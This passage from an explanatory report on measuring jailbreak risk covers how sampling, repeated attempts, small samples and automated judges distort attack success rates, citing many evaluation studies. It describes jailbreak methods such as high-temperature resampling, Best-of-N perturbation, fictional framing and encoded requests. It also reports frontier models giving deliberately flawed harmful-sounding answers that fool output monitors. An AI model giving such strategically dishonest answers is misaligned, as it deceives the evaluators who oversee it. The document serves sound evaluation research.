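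The researchers then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every configuration, to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. The one-shot rate mostly stayed near 0.2, as the previous section described, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures the model became less likely to comply with many of the requests, but more requests went from practically no chance of compliance on a single attempt to a slight one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the mean, but not over 49 attempts, where even a small chance per attempt gives a good chance of at least one success. The high success rates came from combining varied sampling with many attempts, and hardly at all from settings that made a typical answer more harmful.

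Repeating a plain request can work nearly as often as an elaborate jailbreak. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, each method got about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, the plain request, got one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and the attack success rate reached 0.83. The earlier study's rate for the plain requests was 0.31. Its best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

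The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the small difference between them means little. Chouldechova and colleagues found many innocuous items in this request set, so 0.83 is not the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfilled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers don't measure how often a current model complies. But the way attempts are counted affects the result for any model that is not certain to refuse.

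A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but the effect also appears at ordinary settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. With one answer per request, the attack success rate was zero. With 100 answers, it was 100% according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a model judge with a stricter rubric, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. Some of the rise comes from incoherent answers and judging errors, which are also more likely to occur in 100 answers than in one, but the reading by hand suggests that much of it is real.

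Attack rankings are just as sensitive to how the attempts are set up. On another old model, Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in layers of fiction. When rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the fictional attack had one answer, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and the fictional attack 32%. When they cut rewriting to a single search and gave the fictional attack five answers, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the fictional attack. The reversal cannot be attributed to the number of attempts alone, because the structure of the search also changed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests with the same number of attempts as the attack, and plotting the success rate against the number of attempts.

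### The average, any attempt or every attempt

A tester who has several attempts at each request can calculate the average success rate over all attempts, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, or the share on which every attempt succeeded. Capability researchers usually call these pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, and count an attempt as a success if the model completed the task.

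If the tester has m answers to a request, c of them successful, there is no need to run new batches of k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard estimates for one request, writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k answers from m:

any of k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

every one of k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

With one success in ten answers and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them leave out the success. The any-attempt estimate is therefore 50%. Treating the observed 10% as the true success rate per attempt would give 41%. The every-attempt estimate is zero, because any five answers include at least four failures.

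The three rates can differ greatly, even for strong current models. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which gives models auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average success rate of 69% over eight runs. It succeeded at least once on 87% of the tasks and every time on 44%. If it had the same 69% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on nearly all of them and all eight times on only about 5%. So Opus 5.5 must be reliable on some tasks and nearly always fail on others.

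Model rankings also depend on how repeated attempts are scored. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, the highest rate of the models tested, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by success in every attempt.

The average suits claims about ordinary use, where most people ask once, provided that the test requests resemble what people send. The any-attempt rate suits claims about a persistent attacker, who needs only one harmful answer. For that rate, the tester should set k to the number of attempts an attacker could plausibly make. That number may be small if the provider suspends accounts after repeated violations, and is practically unlimited if the attacker has the model's weights.

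A reliability claim calls for the every-attempt rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe it as a check on whether success is consistently reproducible. In a safety test, success from the developer's point of view is a refusal or other harmless answer. A model passes every one of k attempts exactly when no attempt produces harmful compliance, so

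every-attempt pass rate = 1 − best-of-k attack success rate

A developer who wants to claim that a model reliably refuses therefore needs to measure its pass rate over repeated attempts, just as a tester modelling a persistent attacker does. A one-shot pass rate of 99% does not support the claim, because if every request has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, the pass rate over 100 attempts is 37%.

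In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developer can identify and work on them, while the other may fail on different tasks in each run. The researchers recommend running every task several times, and use five runs in their own work.

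### Choosing the best of many attacks

Reporting only the best of many attacks can also raise the reported attack success rate, even when every attack is equally weak. In the previous section's example of 30 jailbreaks, each with a true success rate of 10% and tried on the same 30 requests, the highest-scoring jailbreak will succeed about 22% of the time on average. The difference is due to luck, because the tester has picked the jailbreak that happened to work most often on these requests.

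The error grows with the number of jailbreaks tried. With only three such jailbreaks to choose from, the highest-scoring one would average about 15%. Two equally safe models would then appear to differ by seven points if a tester tried 30 jailbreaks on one and three on the other. Using more requests reduces the error. With 30 jailbreaks and 300 requests, the highest-scoring jailbreak would average about 14%.

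Testers can prevent this by choosing the attack on a development set and measuring it on a separate test set, provided that they split the requests before looking at any results. In the example, the chosen attack's expected score on the test set is 10%, the true rate, because its lucky successes don't carry over to new requests. If some attacks really are better than others, the development set still helps to find them, but fewer requests remain for the final measurement. The two sets also have to differ in substance, because some of the lucky successes would carry over to paraphrases of the development requests.

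Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success rate of the best single attack in a pool from the any-attack rate. The best single attack is the one with the highest success rate over the whole request set. The any-attack rate counts a request as broken if at least one attack in the pool works on it, so successes on different requests can come from different attacks.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for an automated attack with three alternative system prompts. Against Mistral 7B, the best of the three succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. The 88% rate applies to an attacker who can try all three. Reporting it is legitimate if the tester fixed the set of attacks in advance and states its size, since adding attacks can only raise the rate. Comparing it with the rate for a single attack is misleading.

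### What a small sample can show

Suppose a model passes all 50 requests in a test. Its true one-shot attack success rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent draws, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gets a perfect score on 50 requests, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 5.8%. For 30 requests, the number in CAISI's main cyber test, the bound is about 9.5%. A model with a true failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of requests. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

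Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to existing benchmarks. A perfect score on the 520 requests of AdvBench, a widely used set, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. This is evidence against common failures. But if one request in 10,000 would produce a catastrophic answer, a model would still get a perfect score about 95% of the time. Kaur calculates that testers would need nearly 30,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

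A small test that tries each request only once can be especially misleading about how often a model fails under repeated attempts. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request has a 61% chance of getting through 50 requests, tried once each, without a failure. Someone who sent it the same 50 requests 392 times each would probably break 49 of them.

Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur considers a model that fails on 1% of requests and a successor that fails on 0.5%. A tester would need about 3,679 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With HarmBench's 400 requests, the chance is under 19%.

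### Comparing two models on the same requests

Models A and B are much further apart, but 100 requests still leave wide uncertainty. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical size of random error, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the 14-point gap has an interval of about 0 to 28 points. The data are compatible with almost no difference and with a very large one.

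However, the samples are not independent, because both models got the same 100 requests. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and this affects both models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *paired analysis*, which takes the difference between the models on each request and calculates the error from those differences. Requests that both models pass or both fail contribute no difference, so the result depends on the requests where they disagree. If b is the number of requests on which the judge flagged only A, and c the number on which it flagged only B, the standard error is approximately

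√[b + c − (c − b)²/n] / n

All the rows below are consistent with 46 flags for A and 60 for B.

| Only A flagged | Only B flagged | Both flagged | 95% interval for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 46 | 7 to 21 points |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 4 to 24 points |
| 26 | 40 | 20 | −2 to 30 points |

In the top row, A fails only where B also fails, and the evidence that B complies more often is fairly strong. In the bottom row, the models have quite different weaknesses, and the interval includes zero. Published pass rates alone do not show which row applies, so a reader also needs the result for each request.

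Pairing usually narrows the interval, because models tend to succeed or fail on the same items. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. For tests with more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a repeated-measures analysis that gives the same result as the paired test when there are only two.

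### Repeated answers are not new requests

Collecting more answers to the same requests can make the interval misleadingly narrow. Suppose a tester sends 20 requests 50 times each, and the model always complies with two of them and never with the rest. The attack success rate is 10%. If the tester treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%. But the test sampled only 20 requests, and the exact 95% interval for two failures in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%.

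Statisticians call a group of related observations a *cluster*. With m answers in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same cluster, the usual correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the example ρ is 1, so the 1,000 answers count as 20 independent ones. Even a weak correlation reduces the effective sample size. With 25 answers per request and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 294 independent ones.

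Translations, paraphrases and jailbroken versions of one request also form clusters that tend to succeed or fail together, so OpenAI's 60 questions in roughly 20 variations each were not 1,200 independent tests. Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic models on a reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large after he allowed for questions that shared a passage. If a person probes a model a hundred times and adapts each attempt to the last answer, the attempts are even less independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and repeating it independently would mean starting again with a different tester.

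Kaur finds a real case in the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, 1,640 in all, and on four prompts the model gave a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The document does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

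A simple remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole requests, with all their answers, instead of single answers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does this for its 507 tasks. GPT-5.2's average success rate was 46.28%, with an interval of 43.12% to 49.44%. Treating the 10,140 attempts as independent would have shrunk the margin from about three points each way to about one. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

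Extra answers do have some value. Suppose a test has n requests with K answers to each. The variance of its average rate is

(τ² + w/K) / n

where τ² is the variance of p between requests and w is the average variance of single answers to the same request. More answers shrink only w/K. In Miller's example, where p is evenly spread from 0 to 1, going from one answer to two cuts the total variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond that point the tester needs more requests.

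Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut for removing the noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A model that complies with a request three times in ten at its normal setting may refuse every time at temperature 0. The test would then consistently record a pass, even though the model will comply with the same request for many users at the normal setting.

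### What NIST's mixed models add

How much the variation between requests matters depends on what the tester wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers vary randomly, and the tester can make that uncertainty as small as they like by collecting more answers to the same questions. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty that more answers to those questions cannot remove. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the wider population of questions.

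Most safety claims concern the wider population. To estimate performance there, Keller and colleagues propose *generalized linear mixed models*, an established method in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version for a safety test, if p is the probability that target model j complies with request i, then

log[p / (1 − p)] = aⱼ + bᵢ

Here aⱼ measures how readily the target model complies in general, and bᵢ measures how readily models comply with that request. The method treats the bᵢ as random draws from a common distribution and estimates all the parameters together from the results of all the target models.

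Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three capability benchmarks. It gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. There are some ways to check these assumptions, but if they are badly wrong, the intervals will be wrong too.

It also separates variation in scores between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, an article about the publication, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the models were less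 consistent. The same separation would help distinguish a model like E from a model like F in a safety test.

The estimates for individual questions can reveal which questions are faulty. If nearly every model complies with a supposedly harmful request, including models that refuse almost everything else, someone should check whether the request is harmful. Such a check might have caught the dating-app questions in the 160-request set much earlier.

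None of these methods corrects a judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose A and B comply equally often, and the whole 14-point gap arises because the judge wrongly flags more of B's answers. At the same rates, increasing the number of requests from 100 to 10,000 would narrow the interval for the gap from about 0–28 points to about 13–15 points. The narrower interval would exclude the true difference, which is still zero, by a wide margin.

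## How automated judges score answers and where they fail

A judge can flag a harmless answer, which raises the attack success rate, or miss a harmful one, which lowers it. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

Judges can err in opposite directions on the same text. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four open-weight judges on 596 answers from the HarmBench project, each with labels from three people. One judge was HarmBench's own trained classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short rubric. Gao's figures imply that the four would have reported very different attack success rates:

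| Judge | True positive rate | Precision | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |
| Majority of human labels | | | 45% |

Gao did not tune the rubric, so its wording may have caused some of the misses. Adding harmless text around a harmful answer, such as an opening refusal, also changed many of the general models' verdicts.

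### Four kinds of judge

Early automated judges used a *keyword rule*, which searches the answer for refusal phrases. The rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 such phrases, has at least ten characters and does not begin with an error message or a block notice from the provider. The rule costs nothing and always gives the same result, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 answers. But it ignores the request and the meaning of the answer. It counts a polite change of subject as a successful attack, and if a model apologises with one of the listed phrases and then complies in full, it counts the answer as a refusal. The researchers also used a model judge to check that their conclusions held under both methods.

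A *trained classifier* receives the request and the answer, and returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Its developers start with a language model (Llama 2 13B, in HarmBench's case) and train it further on labelled examples. It takes little compute to run, and its weights stay fixed. However, its training examples come from particular models and attacks, and it may do worse on others. Some earlier studies used toxicity classifiers instead. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu explains that these are a poor substitute because a model can give dangerous instructions in neutral language, or use toxic language without answering the request.

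A *general model with a rubric* receives the request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a label or a set of scores. Testers can adapt it to a new kind of harm by rewriting the rubric, but the verdict depends on the rubric's wording as well as the model. Some rubrics call for one overall verdict, while others break the task into parts, like that of the StrongREJECT judge from Souly and colleagues. A newer method, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

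*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this kind that FAR.AI uses on frontier models. GPT-5.4-mini scores each answer from 0 to 1 separately on compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content the answer contains. An attack counts as successful only if the answer scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare but causes the judge to miss more harmful answers. On 600 human-labelled answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

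These misses probably make FAR.AI's published counts of universal jailbreaks too low. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in some domain, and in biology the judge missed a third of the true successes. If the judge missed a third of the successes of a jailbreak that worked on every biology request, that jailbreak would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The judge must have missed a smaller share for some jailbreaks, because ten passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3.

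A *reasoning model with a rubric* receives the same material and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This can reduce the influence of an answer's style on the verdict, and it gives the tester an explanation to check. When the model is wrong, it is typically also very confident, which makes its mistakes hard to filter out.

### Eight judges on the same answers

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tests how much the choice of judge matters when everything else stays the same. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and sent the resulting 900 prompts to each of two target models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges, all using the same rubric, then classified each of the 1,800 answers as refusal, evasion (no refusal, but no usable harmful detail either), compliance, or gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as a reference, though Bin Safi does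 not treat its labels as the truth.

| Judge | Compliance, first set | Compliance, second set | Non-refusal, first set | Non-refusal, second set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
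| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

On the first set, the highest non-refusal rate is 1.6 times the lowest, but the highest compliance rate is nearly 25 times the lowest. The three smallest judges cause most of this spread. Without them, the highest compliance rate is about twice the lowest, which is still enough to reorder many published comparisons.

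The small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasion. The rubric describes evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or a general educational overview, and several of the attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of these as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 as compliant. Bin Safi suspects that a small model asked for a one-word verdict judges an answer by its style, but has not tested this by changing the instructions. Size alone does not explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than gpt-oss-120b, a model more than five times its size.

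Small judges can also label too many answers as compliant. The 7B model allam-2-7b gave that label to 435 of the first 900 answers, while the reference judge gave it to 152.

The reference judge is probably too lenient itself. Four people labelled samples of the answers, and their labels suggest compliance rates of 27% on the first set and 28% on the second. The samples were small, and the interval for the second set runs from 19% to 41%. Even so, its lower end is above the reference judge's 14.2%.

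### How a judge can agree 78% of the time and find nothing

On the second set, Llama 3.1 8B did not find a single compliant answer, yet it gave the same label as the reference judge on 78% of the items. The label counts show how this happened:

| Judge | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

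Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the stronger reference judge on 702 of the 900 answers, or 78%. A program that always printed "refusal" would have agreed on 644, or 71.6%. Refusals are common and easy to recognise, so they dominate the agreement figure. The attack success rate, however, depends on the compliant answers. Llama 3.1 8B mislabelled all 128 answers that the reference judge had found compliant, calling 96 of them evasions and 32 refusals. A developer who used it as the judge would have reported a perfect pass rate for Gemma 3 12B and could have cited the 78% agreement in support.

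The problem is visible in the class counts, without any human labels. If a judge labels 180 answers as evasions and none as compliance, someone should read those answers. When several judges have labelled the same answers, Bin Safi proposes a more formal check, which treats a judge as suspect if its count for a class is at most a third of the second-highest count. To keep one judge that overuses the class from setting the standard, the comparison uses the second-highest count rather than the highest and excludes any judge that agrees with the reference no more often than a program that always printed the most common label. On the second set, the second-highest compliance count was 164, so a judge with 54 or fewer fails the check, as all three small judges did. The check needs a reasonable number of positive cases, and it gives no result if no judge puts at least 10% of the answers in the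 class. Bin Safi recommends printing the class counts as one of eight disclosures.

Some validation studies compare only totals, not the labels on individual answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o against human labels on 300 answers and reported a discrepancy of 4.6%. People had labelled 136 of the answers unsafe and GPT-4o had labelled 150 unsafe, so the 4.6% is the difference between two totals. With those totals, GPT-4o and the human labels could agree on anywhere from 5% to 95% of the individual answers. The true figure is presumably near the top of that range, but the totals don't establish it. If errors in the two directions cancel out in one sample, they may not cancel out for a different target model.

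### Rulings made after the labels

The boundary between refusal and evasion can change after the judge has finished. After Claude Opus 5 labelled the first set, Bin Safi made three further decisions about how to treat certain answers. Some answers gave the protective opposite of the request, such as explaining how to protect card data when asked how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. A rule for empty answers lowered it by 0.8 points, and reconciling the labels from three separate sessions raised it by another 8.2 points.

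The overall non-refusal rate rose by about 16 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%. A tester who counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would report a success rate about 16 points higher on the same text, but one who counts only compliance would report almost no change.

A rubric can also lack a category that some answers need. One of the nine attack types disguises the request by encoding it, and Qwen2.5 7B often decoded it wrongly and answered a different question. On these 100 prompts, the reference judge found 99 non-refusals and no compliance. The eight judges' counts of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100 because the rubric didn't cover sincere answers to wrongly decoded requests.

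Judges are also somewhat random. The reference judge labelled each answer three times, and its labels differed on 12.1% of the first set. These differences mostly cancelled out over 900 answers, so its compliance rate varied only between 16.6% and 17.0%. They may not cancel out in a comparison of attacks with 30 or 50 answers each.

### Near-chance accuracy on disputed answers

The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where Schwinn and colleagues tested four trained judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They took 100 random requests from HarmBench and sent them to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests plainly, with repeated sampling, and under four attacks. Two of the attacks append optimised text to the request, and one of these uses a judge's scores to guide the optimisation. The third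 has another model rewrite the request. The fourth, Best-of-N, randomly changes the request up to 10,000 times and selects the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

StrongREJECT's trained judge then scored the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The labels measure whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

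Schwinn and colleagues tested the four judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was not much better, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the target model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

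A stricter or looser threshold would not have helped much. A common measure of how well a judge ranks answers is the probability that it scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell them apart. For JailJudge scoring Llama 3.1 8B's answers, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

The paper's counts and percentages for the labels don't match. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is only 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper also says that the number of answers falls steadily from score 1 to score 5. If so, the three harmful scores together cannot make up more than 60% of the answers, and the harmful share must be 22%. Nearly four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged were therefore harmless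 by the human labels.

The main limit of the study is that people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged. Schwinn and colleagues did this to save money, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it removed all the easy cases. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT's would flag every answer in the balanced subset and score exactly 50%, however well it did on other answers.

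Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers. StrongREJECT's judge flags 100 of them, half of which are actually harmful, and the other 900 are refusals. A second judge that gets all the refusals and half of the flagged answers right is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the flagged answers. A judge can therefore be near chance on the flagged answers and still score highly in ordinary validation studies, so its accuracy on those answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on all answers. Errors on the flagged answers can still greatly distort the attack success rate. If the second judge flags all 100, it reports a rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT's judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it didn't flag.

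### Many attempts collect false positives

An attack that produces many answers gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers and is almost certain to flag at least one of 10,000. A test that counts a request as broken after a single flag would then report that the attack succeeded completely, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

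Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N benefited most from such errors. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they adjusted for the judge's precision. The original ranking depended on how many chances each attack gave the judge to err.

One recommendation is to collect several answers that the judge flags as harmful before concluding that the model complied with a request. If 22% of flagged answers are actually harmful, one flagged answer means a 22% chance that the model complied, and ten independent ones mean a 92% chance that it complied at least once. In practice, ten flagged answers provide less certainty than that, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other and a judge may misread them all for the same reason.

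Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score based on entropy. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, then

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, this score is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though most of the verdicts were wrong. The judges shared errors, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that the other three all got wrong. A majority vote can remove mistakes that judges make separately, but not mistakes that most of them share.

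### Some harms are harder to judge than others

Explicit violence is usually easier to recognise than bad financial advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six general models judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. Of the English answers, 300 concerned regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores and visa extensions, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether GPT-4o mini had refused, whether the answer was safe and whether it contained warnings.

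To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha, a measure of agreement between judges, is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would if their labels were shuffled. On whether an answer was safe, the judges agreed 92% of the time for violence, with an alpha of 0.60. For regulated advice they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

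The reason is that nearly every judge repeated one verdict for almost all the answers. Suppose five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe. Pairs of judges then agree 67% of the time on average, but alpha is −0.2 and the verdicts don't show which answers are worse. Something similar happened here because the judges disagreed about what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges labelled most of it safe.

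Judges were more consistent on questions about visible features. Alpha for whether the model had refused was 0.90 on the violent subjects. Judges had more trouble noticing what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of one answer as unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too. The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been right about the advice.

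Timm and colleagues, who did have human labels, also found large differences between subjects. Their judge missed 33% of the harmful answers in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, and its false positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%. Two models with the same overall rate of harmful compliance can therefore get different scores if one fails mostly on biology and the other on cybersecurity.

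### Reasoning judges when false alarms must be rare

Reasoning usually improves a judge's accuracy, but it can make the judge worse at the low false positive rates that some uses require. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier based on Llama 3 8B and ran it with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and answers. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. They then made the threshold for "unsafe" stricter until the classifier wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

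For 1,000 safe texts and 100 unsafe ones, the default verdicts with reasoning would give about 153 false alarms and 77 correct flags. The strict threshold would cut the false alarms to about ten, but the classifier would then catch only 14 unsafe texts, compared with 40 if it skipped the reasoning.

A stricter threshold works only if a judge is less confident when it is wrong. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, whether or not the judgment was correct. In one example, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but the probability rose to 99% as the reasoning turned to scams and vulnerable viewers.

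Averaging a judge's scores with and without reasoning may help. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the model caught 58.0% of errors at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning alone. However, they tested detection of false statements in answers to questions about documents, so the result may not carry over to safety.

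These results agree with Bin Safi's, in which the judges that reasoned before answering avoided the collapse into evasion. Reasoning seems to help a judge look past an answer's style. This is valuable in a test with one answer per request and a default verdict. In a test that draws thousands of answers per request, the false positive rate matters more, and even 1% would be far too high.

### Answers that sound harmful but would not work

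A judge that reads an answer correctly can still overestimate its danger. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some frontier models responded to harmful requests with answers that sounded harmful but contained subtle errors that made them useless. More capable models did this more convincingly. The answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested. Simple classifiers that used the model's internal activations could reliably detect them, but outside testers can't access a closed model's activations.

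Later work has addressed missing content more than wrong content. Timm and colleagues check for specific harmful details, which catches an answer that is enthusiastic but empty. Their human labellers, who were not subject experts, required technical answers to be specific and coherent enough for an expert to assess, but did not assess accuracy themselves. Schwinn and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of their labels, and Bin Safi did not check whether the compliant answers would work.

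A test of whether a model is willing to help can reasonably ignore accuracy, since a model that tries and fails may succeed after its next upgrade. Ignoring accuracy becomes a problem when people read the result as a measure of how much practical help an attacker would get. If one model gives 20 working answers to 100 requests, and another gives 20 plausible answers with deliberate errors, nearly all current judges would give both an attack success rate of 20%.

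### When judges do well

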